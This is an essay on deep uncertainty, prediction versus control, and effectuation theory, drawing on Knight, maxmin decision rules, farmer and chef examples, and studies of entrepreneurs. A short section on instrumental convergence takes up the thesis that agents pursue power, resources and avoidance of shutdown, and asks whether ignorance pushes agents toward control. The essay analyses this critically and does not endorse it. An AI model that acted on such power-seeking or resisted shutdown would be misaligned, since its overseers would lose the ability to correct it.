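# Why agents facing deep uncertainty may favor control over prediction

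## Deep uncertainty, prediction and control

Suppose a farmer on a river plain has no records to estimate how likely a flood is this year. The farmer could study the river or build a levee. Studying the river is *prediction*, which here means improving one's estimate of what will happen and adapting one's actions to it. Building the levee is *control*, which means acting to change which outcomes occur or how likely they are. Both cost money, so spending on one leaves less for the other.

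Researchers who study expert entrepreneurs report that, in markets nobody can forecast, the entrepreneurs mostly stop forecasting and work on what they can influence. Their principle is that whoever can control the future need not predict it. This may be sound advice for any capable agent in the same state of ignorance, whether a firm, a government or a machine, or it may be a habit that suits only certain people in certain markets. To find out which, we need to define that state of ignorance, and most work on doing so goes back to a distinction the economist Frank Knight made a century ago.

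### Risk and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so the loss is a fixed cost and adds no uncertainty to the business. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but if it covers enough houses, it can turn fire losses into a fixed cost too. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory has no comparable group of cases to count. The manufacturer has to estimate the outcome and then judge how far to trust the estimate. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that such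 a judgment is correct.

"Deep uncertainty" is a current name for roughly this condition. It means uncertainty that the agent cannot express as one probability distribution, sometimes because the agent cannot even list the possible outcomes. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, write that effectuation, the theory that grew out of the studies of expert entrepreneurs, bases its advice on Knight's distinction. They also complain that later scholars focus on the word "unmeasurable", which describes only what uncertainty is not. They read Knight as having a fuller view, in which the world is partly indeterminate, people know it only in part, and they act on subjective beliefs.

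Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. Someone who has to bet on a draw from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, must bet as if the chances were even. If Knight is right, a farmer facing one flood season should settle on a probability and proceed as usual, and deep uncertainty has no special consequences for the choice.

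The statistician Leonard Savage gave this position its strongest support. He showed that agents who obey certain axioms, none of which presupposes probabilities, should act as if they were maximizing expected utility under some subjective probability (Heal and Millner, 2017). Milton Friedman later denied that Knight's distinction was valid, arguing that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

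The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the argument that, since choices reveal subjective probabilities, deep uncertainty does not exist. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) grants that choices reveal such probabilities, but notes that the choices of his two Labrador retrievers do too when they meet cars and strangers, and this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. This seems a good answer to the claim that deep uncertainty does not exist. It is a weaker answer to Savage, because anyone who wants to choose differently under deep uncertainty still has to say which of the usual axioms to give up.

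### How deep the uncertainty goes

Deep uncertainty comes in grades, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The mildest grade is *unknown probabilities*, where the agent can list what might happen but cannot say how likely each outcome is. The farmer is in this position if the only possibilities are a flood and a dry year. Sunstein separates "bounded" uncertainty, where one knows, say, that a probability lies between 10% and 20%, from "pure" uncertainty, where one knows no such bounds. A band from 1.99% to 2% is practically the same as risk, and a band from 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that the bands are usually manageable.

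With *unknown outcomes*, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Sunstein calls this ignorance. Knight briefly allowed for it when he described events so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. Suppose the farmer has thought carefully about floods and droughts, and then a new dam upstream slowly turns the soil salty. Even a very good estimate of the probability of a flood would not have helped the farmer with the salt.

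Agents may also have *unclear goals*, meaning that they do not know what they will want or how to weigh one result against another. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organization RAND, includes this in its definition of deep uncertainty, in which experts or stakeholders may not agree on the right model of a system, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Knight gave the everyday example of consumers, who rarely order goods in advance because they do not know what they will want, how much of it, or how badly, so producers have to guess. A farmer who may sell the land next spring has the same problem when deciding whether to build a levee that takes ten years to pay for itself.

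The formal rules for choice mostly address the mildest grade of deep uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown. They take the possible outcomes and the value of each as given, so their results do not necessarily hold when the outcomes or values are also unknown.

### Choosing with one probability and with many

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice. The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability function, which gives each state of the world a number for how likely it is. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities weighted by those probabilities,

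E(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where f(s) is what option f leads to in state s. The agent should choose the option with the highest total. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory, and lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

An *imprecise credence* is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent the agent's beliefs. This is useful because evidence often doesn't support anything more precise. If someone gives 0.75 as the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, we can fairly ask why it isn't 0.75001. But an option then has many expected utilities,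 one for each member of the committee, so the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility may no longer identify a best option.

The *maxmin rule* evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities the agent takes seriously, and selects the option for which that figure is highest. It is less pessimistic than the older "maximin" rule that Sunstein discusses, which compares options only by their worst single outcome. The two rules coincide when the agent takes every possible probability seriously, including certainty of the worst outcome.

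An example made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the maxmin rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maxmin yields both because it compares the worst cases. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on blue might have no chance of winning. A bet on "not red" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "not blue" might win with probability only 1/3. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that find this pattern less common than its reputation suggests, and a rival explanation that people simply suspect someone has rigged the odds.

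In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler answer Savage with axioms for the maxmin rule. The usual independence axiom requires that if an agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with any third option to the same mixture of g with that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when the third option has the same payoff in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either one. Ellsberg's urn shows why one might accept this axiom. Either a bet on blue or a bet on yellow could have no chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains.

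It is less clear that rationality *requires* such caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines maxmin with a more reticent rule, under which it is objectively rational to choose f over g only if f does at least as well under every probability in the set. Where the probabilities disagree, the paper uses maxmin, but only as a "subjective" standard. In an example from Sunstein, one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Someone who considers only the worst case would choose the first, giving up a possible 5 at the top to save 1 at the bottom. That is sensible if the 1 is a matter of life and death, but rather odd otherwise.

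### What counts as control

Knight listed "control of the future" and "increased power of prediction" among the ways to meet uncertainty, and thought both so obvious that they hardly needed discussion. Decision analysts have since put a monetary value on each. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) describe the value of clairvoyance as the most one should pay to observe an uncertain variable before deciding, and the value of control as the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to set that variable, or its probabilities, in the best way.

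Control in this sense requires a variable that responds to the agent's decision. Shachter and Heckerman call a variable *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state of the world, it takes the same value whatever the agent chooses. A doctor's choice of treatment may affect whether a patient recovers, but the patient's genotype is unresponsive to it. The farmer's levee doesn't change the rainfall, but it does affect whether water reaches the field, and that is the variable the farmer controls.

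The same test separates control from several things that resemble it. A *robust plan* does acceptably across many possible futures without changing or forecasting them. For example, a farmer can sow a crop that survives standing water, but the field will flood as often as before. *Flexibility* means keeping later choices open, as when the farmer leaves half the field unsown until early summer. This doesn't make a flood less likely, but it lets the farmer respond to one. To respond well, the farmer will need some prediction or observation at that point.

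People can feel in control without being in control. Knight observed that people's confidence in their judgment and their ability to execute is largely independent of how good those really are, and that this confidence governs what they do. A farmer who has piled up loose earth may sleep as soundly as one who has built a proper levee, though only the levee changes whether the field floods. An observer who sees entrepreneurs acting boldly to shape the future therefore cannot tell from their boldness alone whether they have control or only feel that they do.

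### A farmer, a forecast and a levee

In a numerical example, a tender crop is worth 100 if the year is dry and nothing if the field floods. A hardy crop is worth 40 either way. The farmer can pay 4 for a forecast that is right 90% of the time in both dry years and flood years, and plant accordingly. Or the farmer can pay 32 to build a levee that will certainly hold, and plant the tender crop behind it. Utility equals the payoff, and the farmer knows that the probability of a flood is 0.3.

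| Option | Average payoff if no flood comes | Average payoff if a flood comes | Expected value at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, then plant to match | 90 | 32 | 72.6 |
| Tender crop | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Levee and tender crop | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Hardy crop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The tender crop earns an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, the levee leaves 100 − 32 = 68 in any weather, and the hardy crop always earns 40. The forecast is right nine times in ten, and the farmer plants the tender crop when it indicates "dry" and the hardy crop when it indicates "flood". In a dry year, the farmer earns 100 nine times in ten and 40 the other time, for an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. In a flood year, the farmer earns 40 nine times in ten and nothing the other time, for an average of 36. Weighting these averages by the chance of each kind of year gives 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 36 = 76.6, and subtracting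 the fee of 4 leaves 72.6.

The forecast is therefore the better buy, but only because it costs less. Before costs, it adds 6.6 to the 70 that the tender crop earns unaided, and even a perfect forecast would add only 12. Complete protection from floods adds 30, but the levee costs 32, while the forecast costs 4. The forecast would be worth nothing to a farmer who meant to plant the same crop regardless. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* explains that information in general has no value if the best decision is the same whatever one observes. All of these benefits are calculated using the 0.3 probability of a flood, which a farmer under deep uncertainty does not have.

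### The bearing on instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. According to this thesis, an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both have a use for money and computers, and a reason to avoid being switched off.

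If deep uncertainty pushes every capable agent toward control, it gives the thesis further support. This support would be unusual because it would come from what agents do not know and would hold across very different goals. But the levee gives a farmer control over only one field. Formal work on the thesis defines *power* more broadly, as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and a farmer may badly want the levee without wanting power in this sense. Formal work on the incentives of AI agents uses the narrower notion of control. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive" by restricting the value of control to variables that the agent's own decision can influence. An argument from deep uncertainty to power-seeking must therefore show both that ignorance leads agents to seek control over the particular things that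 matter to them and that this leads them to seek power in general.

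## How effectual reasoning works

The case for control over prediction comes mainly from the business scholar Saras Sarasvathy, who recorded expert entrepreneurs thinking aloud as they worked through decisions for an imaginary start-up. They mostly criticized market research, and she concluded that they distrusted forecasts of every kind. In 2001 she named their way of thinking *effectuation*. Someone who uses *effectual reasoning* starts from the means at hand, limits the possible loss, and lets goals take shape as partners join, whereas someone who uses *predictive reasoning* fixes a goal, forecasts, and chooses the best means to reach it. Sarasvathy calls predictive reasoning "causal" reasoning, a term unrelated to causal decision theory in philosophy.

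According to Sarasvathy's *Effectuation* (2024), predictive reasoners believe that we can control the future to the extent that we can predict it, while effectual reasoners believe that we don't need to predict it to the extent that we can make do with what we already control. She gives the example of an umbrella. People who trust the weather forecast can decide each morning whether to carry one, while people who always carry one can ignore the forecast. Like the farmer's levee, the umbrella offers protection without affecting whether it rains.

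### When Sarasvathy recommends it

Sarasvathy lists three conditions that together call for effectual reasoning: Knightian uncertainty, goal ambiguity and isotropy.

Sarasvathy defines *Knightian uncertainty* more narrowly than Knight did. She describes an urn that holds an unknown number of balls in unknown colors. Someone who keeps drawing from it will gradually learn its contents, so she calls this plain "uncertainty" and accepts that prediction can work there, though the learning takes time and money. Knightian uncertainty is like an urn full of random objects, where no number of draws helps anyone predict the next one. A farmer with no flood records faces only plain uncertainty, because he could watch the river for thirty years. Sarasvathy's case against prediction is therefore strongest where people cannot list the possible outcomes.

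*Goal ambiguity* means that people have aspirations but no clearly specified goals. Someone may badly want to run a business without knowing what kind.

She takes the term *isotropy* from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that any fact might turn out to be relevant to any other. In principle, even botany constrains astronomy, if we could find a way to connect them. In business, this means nobody can tell beforehand which information matters. This is a particular problem for forecasters, who have to decide what data to collect before they know what is relevant.

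The conditions don't always occur together. A doctor facing an unknown disease has no probabilities and no idea which symptoms matter, but knows that the patient should recover. The doctor can still try small, reversible treatments and enlist colleagues, but can't sensibly let those colleagues change the goal. The same would hold for an artificial agent with a fixed final goal.

### Two ways to start a restaurant

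Sarasvathy's standard example is a woman who wants to open an Indian restaurant. In the version from the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition*, a predictive entrepreneur starts by researching the restaurant industry in her city. She uses the research to choose a location, divides the market into segments, and picks her target customers by their estimated returns. Then she designs a restaurant that will appeal to them, raises the money, hires a team, and runs the marketing and daily operations. Nearly all of these later steps depend on the research being right.

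If she reasons effectually, the result depends on who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. In the textbook's example, she is a good Indian chef. The invented details below show how she could then use Sarasvathy's five principles as a procedure.

She starts with the *bird in hand*, the means she already has. She can cook, she enjoys company, and several of her friends work in offices downtown. With these she could cater, teach, bottle a sauce or cook in someone else's restaurant. Sarasvathy leaves money out of this list at this stage because thinking about money draws attention to what is missing.

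The chef chooses among these ideas by *affordable loss*, deciding what she is willing to lose rather than estimating what each idea would earn. In Sarasvathy's example, an entrepreneur sets aside six months of nights and weekends and $5,000. Until these run out, the entrepreneur can carry on without second-guessing the decision to start. Once they do, the entrepreneur should think seriously about quitting.

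Next the chef talks to anyone who will listen, and works with those who make real commitments. Sarasvathy calls this the *crazy quilt*, after a quilt sewn from whatever scraps people bring. Suppose an office manager pays in advance for a month of lunches, and a café owner lends the chef a kitchen that stands empty in the mornings. Each commitment adds to her means and narrows her goals. She now has a kitchen and some cash, but she has to make weekday lunches and has no time to plan an evening restaurant. Sarasvathy describes these as two cycles, one of expanding resources and one of converging constraints, which continue until a definite product or market emerges.

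Then the chef's car breaks down. Customers have to collect their lunches from the kitchen, and several ask how she makes the food, so she starts selling cooking classes. This is the *lemonade* principle of making use of surprises. The remaining principle, *pilot in the plane*, is the outlook that people make the future, and it underlies the other four. The chef therefore treats her partners as copilots and doesn't wait for trends.

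She ends up with a catering and teaching business that no one would have planned, without having to estimate the city's demand for curry. But she also never finds out whether a restaurant on a busy corner would have earned far more.

Letting partners reshape the goal can also delay what the founder originally wanted to do. Sarasvathy (2024), in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, quotes an expert entrepreneur who wanted only to build a laboratory. Investors liked his technical background but wanted other products, so he made those and built a three-billion-dollar company. He couldn't return to the laboratory until he had trained a successor, which took years.

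### Prediction and control as separate scales

Robert Wiltbank, Nicholas Dew, Stuart Read and Sarasvathy argued in 2006 that people don't have to choose between prediction and control. They treated the two as separate axes, so a strategy can be high or low on each. Sarasvathy now calls the four combinations causal, adaptive, visionary and effectual, and the chef could follow any of them.

| Approach | Prediction | Control | What the chef might do |
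|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | High | Low | Research the market and open where demand looks strongest |
| Adaptive | Low | Low | Open a stall and change the menu as customers react |
| Visionary | High | High | Foresee a craze for Indian lunches and persuade investors to fund the chain that starts it |
| Effectual | Low | High | Cook for offices that have already agreed to buy |

The visionary relies heavily on both prediction and control, so more control need not mean less prediction. But the effectual motto is about how much prediction is needed, and it implies that prediction becomes less useful as control grows. The farmer's example can test this. The tender crop is worth 100, or nothing if the field floods, and the hardy crop is worth 40. When the chance of a flood was 0.3, a perfect forecast was worth 12. Behind a levee that always holds, the forecast is worth nothing, because the farmer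 will plant the tender crop regardless. Behind a levee that halves the chance of a flood to 0.15, the tender crop earns 85 on average, and a perfect forecast would raise this to 91. The forecast is then worth 6, half its original value, so the motto holds so far.

Now suppose the field floods nine years in ten. The farmer plants the hardy crop and earns 40. A perfect forecast would let the farmer switch crops in the rare dry year, for an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so it is worth 6. If a modest levee cuts the chance of a flood to 0.5, the tender crop becomes the better choice at 50, and a perfect forecast would raise the average to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. The forecast is now worth 20, over three times as much as before, because the choice of crop was almost settled without the levee and is much closer with it. The motto is true of complete control, but most people have only partial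 control, which can make prediction more valuable.

It can also be hard to tell which approach a situation calls for. Sarasvathy says that the four combinations describe how predictable and controllable things *seem* beforehand, and that even experts misjudge this. Her experts therefore choose which mistake to risk: "when in doubt, treat the future as unpredictable." One of them argues that people who wrongly believe they can predict the future tend to suffer badly for it, while those who wrongly believe they can't will soon find out. The same expert adds that predictable markets attract smarter competitors with more money.

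Competitors are a good reason for a small firm to stay out of predictable markets, but they give a hospital or a flood authority no reason to ignore a reliable forecast. The point about costs applies more widely, though it depends on the case. For example, a town that wrongly treats a hurricane as unpredictable may discover its mistake too late to prepare.

### What the entrepreneur controls

Effectual entrepreneurs have limited control. They control what they put at stake, and they can make agreements with people who are willing. When Richard Branson wanted to start Virgin Atlantic, he asked Boeing to lease him a couple of planes that he could return if the airline failed. The agreement limited his loss, but it gave him no control over passenger demand, rivals' fares or fuel prices.

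Limiting the stakes has a benefit separate from shaping the future. Sarasvathy claims that failures cost less under effectuation, so an entrepreneur can afford to try again, but not that any single venture is more likely to succeed. Suppose someone has $20,000 and every venture has an independent 30% chance of success. Spending all the money on one venture gives a 30% chance of success. Spending $5,000 on each of four ventures gives a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of at least one success. This assumes that a cheap venture is as likely to succeed as an expensive one, which will often be false. When it is true, the entrepreneur benefits from making several small bets even without any influence over the market.

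Affordable loss also differs from the maxmin rule, although both start from what could be lost. Suppose the chef can spend $300 on ingredients for a customer who might not pay, and she has no idea how likely payment is. If she allows for every probability of payment, including zero, her worst expected result is a loss of $300. Under maxmin she would decline the deal, because declining loses nothing. Affordable loss permits the deal as long as she can spare the $300. It rules out ruinous options but leaves her to choose among the rest on other grounds, such as whether the work is worth doing even if it fails.

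People can't be sure they have capped their losses when they don't know everything that could go wrong. The chef may have budgeted for $300 of wasted rice, but if her food makes an entire office ill, the damages could be far larger. Insurance or a limited company would help, but she has to think of the danger first.

The theory is also meant to explain how agents shape their environment. Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues (2008) present effectuation as a logic for designing artifacts, and in her 2024 book Sarasvathy counts markets and institutions among the things entrepreneurs make this way. For example, a market for delivered lunches can form once hundreds of offices, cooks and suppliers have signed up. But the chef can shape that market only with everyone else's consent, and each agreement reduces her freedom as well as her ignorance. If power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about,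 a commitment may increase it, as borrowing a kitchen does, or reduce it, as promising to cook every weekday does.

### Whether commitments replace prediction

Effectual reasoning relies on commitments to serve the purpose that forecasts serve in predictive reasoning. Suppose the office manager promises to buy lunches for a month and pay at the end. This removes the chef's uncertainty about her sales only if the manager keeps the promise. When she buys ingredients because of the promise, she is predicting that the manager will keep it.

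Sarasvathy's own illustration also suggests that control depends on some prediction. She learned to drive in unpredictable traffic like Mumbai's, and on a visit to Germany was astonished by how much order traffic lights created. She rightly concludes that people can impose predictability by agreeing to act predictably, but only to the extent that they commit to heeding the lights. Even then, a driver who goes on green is predicting that other drivers will stop on red, though the lights make that prediction much easier. Similarly, in an essay quoted in SKMurphy's *Saras Sarasvathy's Effectual Reasoning Model for Expert Entrepreneurs*, she advises entrepreneurs to understand and work with the people whose actions make the future, instead of trying to predict it. But understanding a business partner seems to require some idea of what the partner will do.

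In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, Sarasvathy argues that a commitment is the actual deal in the present, not a prediction of a future one. She draws on the experience of Paul Graham, a founder of Viaweb, which made software for online stores. Viaweb talked to nine or ten possible buyers before Yahoo bought it, and something always went wrong. Graham concluded that "it's never a deal till the money's in the bank." On this view, a promise to pay for lunches hardly counts as a commitment, but paying for them in advance does, because a chef who already has the money doesn't need to predict whether it will arrive.

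This works for whatever a partner has already handed over, but most commitments also depend on something the partner has yet to do. The café owner who lent the kitchen on Monday must also leave it unlocked on Tuesday. Paying in advance moves the need for trust from one side to the other, because the manager who has paid must rely on the chef to turn up and cook.

Effectuation theorists have a better reply if they give up the claim that prediction is "unnecessary and irrelevant" and say instead that effectual reasoners need only easy predictions. A rough prediction can be enough when the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. Suppose the chef spends $300 on ingredients and the office owes her $1,200 on delivery, so that she gains $900 if it pays and loses $300 if it doesn't. If the probability of payment is p, her expected gain is 900p − 300(1 − p), which is positive whenever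 p is above 0.25. She doesn't need to know whether p is 0.6 or 0.95. If she instead spent $60,000 on fitting out a restaurant to make a profit of $20,000, she would need a probability of success above 0.75, and she could no longer decide using such vague beliefs. Even an affordable loss can be large compared with the gain. If the office owed her only $400, she would risk the same $300 to gain $100, so p would again have to be above 0.75 and she would need a better idea of whether the office will pay.

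The chef also has to predict only how one person she has met will behave, while a market researcher has to predict the behavior of thousands of strangers. She can make that person more predictable by asking for a deposit, signing a contract or starting with a single week. In this weaker form, the theory seems right about many small ventures. An agent that can't forecast its environment may still find a few parties in it who will make binding commitments, and build on those.

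The reply is weaker when partners can gain by breaking their word. Sarasvathy's experts put little effort into nondisclosure agreements and similar protections, and she credits them with what the economist Herbert Simon called intelligent altruism, an intuitive sense of when to be generous. But judging whom to trust means forecasting how people will behave, even if the forecast is informal. She also argues that opportunists have little reason to join a venture that promises no particular reward. She acknowledges that this protection weakens once commitments have made the venture more predictable, because opportunists can then see what they could gain.

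## Whether effectual reasoning works better: field studies, trials and simulations

Expert entrepreneurs might reason effectually out of habit, whether or not their markets are uncertain. Or they might do it because of uncertainty, but without being more successful as a result. We therefore need to know whether experts really reason this way, whether uncertainty makes people do so, and whether effectual reasoning improves results. The evidence is strongest on the first question and weakest on the third. That weakness matters because an agent has little reason to copy the experts unless their approach gets better results.

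### How experts and novices tackle the same problem

*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared 27 expert entrepreneurs with 37 MBA students. Each expert had founded at least one company, stayed with it for more than ten years and taken it public. The experts had started seven ventures on average. Most of the students had never founded a firm, but they had worked in large organizations for an average of eleven years, so they knew the basics of business.

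All participants read about an imaginary product, a game of entrepreneurship called Venturing, and had to build a company around it. They first explained how they would find out about customers, competitors and growth. The researchers then gave them market research data and asked them to choose which customers to pursue and how to sell to them. Participants had to think aloud throughout, since people who explain their decisions afterward can invent plausible reasons for them. A coder who didn't know the hypotheses then counted particular kinds of remarks in the transcripts.

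| What the researchers counted | 27 experts | 37 students |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they did not believe the market research | 15 | 2 |
| People who proposed customers the research had left out | 12 | 2 |
| People who worried about money or costs | 24 | 16 |
| Remarks about money or costs | 108 | 27 |
| Partnerships mentioned | 21 | 5 |
| Remarks about gut feeling or intuition | 9 | 6 |

The same paper also gives a count of 14 experts and 3 students who disbelieved the forecasts, which barely changes the result. The experts were far more skeptical of the forecasts than the students were, thought more about what they could afford, and looked for partners. They didn't replace the forecasts with intuition, which both groups rarely mentioned.

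Some of these differences are less impressive than they look. The experts talked more than the students, so we should expect them to make more remarks of most kinds. Dew and colleagues also combined items into a "framing score" for each person and found a clear gap between the groups, but they used the items on which the groups had already differed significantly, so some gap was inevitable. And about half of the experts accepted the market research.

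The skeptics also may not have rejected prediction itself. One expert said he would start selling before he had the product: "my market research would actually be hands on actual selling." He expected to learn which prices worked and what put customers off. He would still be predicting, but from early sales, which he trusted more than surveys. A sale would also give him some control if the customer signed a contract.

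The study's design limits what we can conclude about success, because Dew and colleagues chose experts who had already succeeded and did not measure how well anyone's plan for Venturing would have worked. Suppose 90% of all founders reason effectually and it makes no difference to their results. Then about 90% of successful founders will reason effectually too, and a researcher who studies only them could mistake a common habit for the cause of their success. A comparison with founders who had failed would help, but the study compared the experts with students, most of whom had never tried to start a company.

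It is also unclear what caused the difference between the groups. The experts were on average 27 years older than the students. The students were also taking courses that teach predictive reasoning, and Dew and colleagues suspect that this is why they relied on it so heavily. If so, the difference may be due as much to the students' business education as to the experts' expertise.

Dew, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, addressed part of this problem by giving the task to experienced corporate executives, who also thought quite differently from the entrepreneurs. Inexperience in business can't explain that difference. But careers in large companies may teach people to forecast, or people who like forecasting may choose such careers. Either way, the result is at least as consistent with effectual reasoning suiting certain people in certain jobs as with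 any capable agent adopting it.

The experts also differed in how often they used effectual reasoning. Sarasvathy found that 63% of them used it more than 75% of the time. In a reply to critics, Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2016) repeat this figure, accept that experts also use predictive and other approaches, and call for research on when each is appropriate.

### Whether uncertainty leads people to reason effectually

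If effectual reasoning is a response to uncertainty, people should use more of it as uncertainty grows. *The spectrum of perceived uncertainty and entrepreneurial orientation* (Cowden, Karami and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 990 entrepreneurs who ran small firms in Bangladesh, Vietnam and Ghana. In each firm, a founder rated how uncertain the environment was, and a different executive rated how effectually the firm worked. Using two people reduces the risk that one person's mood or answering style produces a false link between the two ratings.

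Cowden and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between uncertainty and firms' use of effectual reasoning. Firms used it less as uncertainty rose from low to moderate, then more as uncertainty rose further. The researchers attribute the fall to people's tendency to protect what they have when they feel threatened. Once uncertainty is so high that people can't preserve the status quo, they have less reason to hold back, so they start to experiment and look for partners.

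Effectuation theory predicts the rising side of the U, which has weaker evidence than the falling side. The downward slope at low uncertainty had a p-value of 0.011, meaning that a slope this steep would be unlikely if there were no real relationship. The upward slope at high uncertainty had a p-value of 0.074, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. However, Cowden and colleagues found the same pattern again in New Zealand, which makes it more believable.

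The pattern also depended on the kind of firm. Cautious firms changed their approach most as uncertainty varied. In bold and innovative firms the U was flatter, and they didn't become more effectual as uncertainty rose from moderate to high. This doesn't quite fit the idea that effectual reasoning is a response to ignorance, because the most entrepreneurial firms seem to have responded least to uncertainty.

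Studies that follow firms over time suggest a different trigger. *Perceived Uncertainty and Behavioral Logic* followed four new technology companies in Beijing and Shanghai for two years. The researchers chose companies working with big data because nobody could know how their technology or markets would turn out. Yet at the start none of the founders perceived any uncertainty, and all of them planned and predicted. They began to feel uncertain only when their plans had unexpected consequences. They then combined predictive and effectual reasoning, and returned to more planning as they felt more certain again.

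If the researchers were right about the industry, these founders faced deep uncertainty from the beginning, but they didn't notice it. An agent can respond only to the uncertainty it recognizes. The founders seem to have moved toward effectual reasoning because a plan had gone wrong. That is a sensible reason to trust plans less, but it is different from judging in advance that the future can't be forecast.

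A larger study, *Understanding dynamics of strategic decision-making* (Reymen and colleagues, 2015), examined 385 decision events in nine technology ventures. It also found that founders combined the two approaches and repeatedly shifted their emphasis between them. *Perceived Uncertainty and Behavioral Logic* reports that the same study compared companies entering existing markets with companies entering new ones and found no systematic link between objective uncertainty and the approach founders used.

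Earlier findings on perceived uncertainty also conflict. Most studies link effectual reasoning to more uncertainty, but some link it to less, possibly because people can be uncertain about different things. Researchers distinguish three types. The lunch-selling chef might not know whether the nearby offices will close (*state uncertainty*). She might know that they will close but not how this will affect her sales (*effect uncertainty*). Or she might not know whether switching to home delivery would save the business (*response uncertainty*). A founder with more experience may have less effect uncertainty and be more willing to experiment, even though the market is no easier to forecast. A survey that combines all three types into a single score could easily find a weak or confusing relationship between uncertainty and effectual reasoning.

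So uncertainty seems to influence how people reason, but not in the simple way the theory suggests. Even a strong link would describe only how people reason, and we also need to know how well that reasoning works for them.

### Whether effectual founders do better

The result most favorable to effectuation comes from a 2009 study of angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. Robert Wiltbank, Read, Dew and Sarasvathy studied 121 of these investors, who had made 1,038 investments in total. *Get It Together!*, by Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, reports that investors who emphasized control had fewer failures than those who emphasized prediction, but no fewer successes.

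The finding that investors who emphasized control had fewer failures goes beyond Sarasvathy's claim, which is only that failures cost less. But the investors chose their own approach. Those who emphasized prediction also made larger investments, so they may have backed different kinds of companies. Investors who prefer control might also choose founders who are easy to work with, or have more time to help them. Any of these differences could reduce failures even if forecasting was useful.

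*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in one journal and found that three of the effectual principles were associated with better performance. Smolka and colleagues identify these as starting from available means, forming partnerships and making use of surprises, and report that affordable loss had no significant relationship with performance.

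The sample is large, but the study measures effectual reasoning only indirectly. Read, Song and Smit had to use data that other researchers had collected, so they looked for stand-ins for each principle. For partnerships, these included the number of a firm's alliances and the number of outsiders on its board. A founder who forecasts demand, works out which ally would be most profitable and signs a deal would count as effectual on this measure. The result is therefore good evidence that ventures with more alliances tend to do better, but weaker evidence that their founders should stop forecasting.

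Smolka and colleagues measured both kinds of reasoning directly, using a 2011 survey of 1,453 university students from 25 countries who ran their own businesses. The students rated how far they had used various predictive and effectual strategies when starting out, and compared their growth in sales, market share and profit with their competitors'. Their average age was 31, and about half had no employees.

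The table below gives the main results as standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.23 means that entrepreneurs who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure tended to perform 0.23 standard deviations better, after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

| Measure | Relationship with performance |
|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.23 |
| Effectual reasoning overall | 0.12 |
| Getting commitments in advance | 0.13 |
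| Staying flexible | 0.10 |
| Experimenting | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Affordable loss | −0.06 |

Both approaches were associated with better performance, but predictive reasoning had nearly twice the effect. The benefit of effectual reasoning was greater among entrepreneurs who also planned, with an interaction of 0.09. This extra benefit seemed to come mostly from combining planning with experiments. Experimenting had little effect on its own, perhaps because a plan helps people decide what to test and how to use the results.

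Entrepreneurs who scored high on prediction also tended to score high on effectuation, with a correlation of 0.58, and nearly three-quarters used the two in roughly equal measure. This is a problem for any study that sorts people into predictors and effectuators, because most founders use both.

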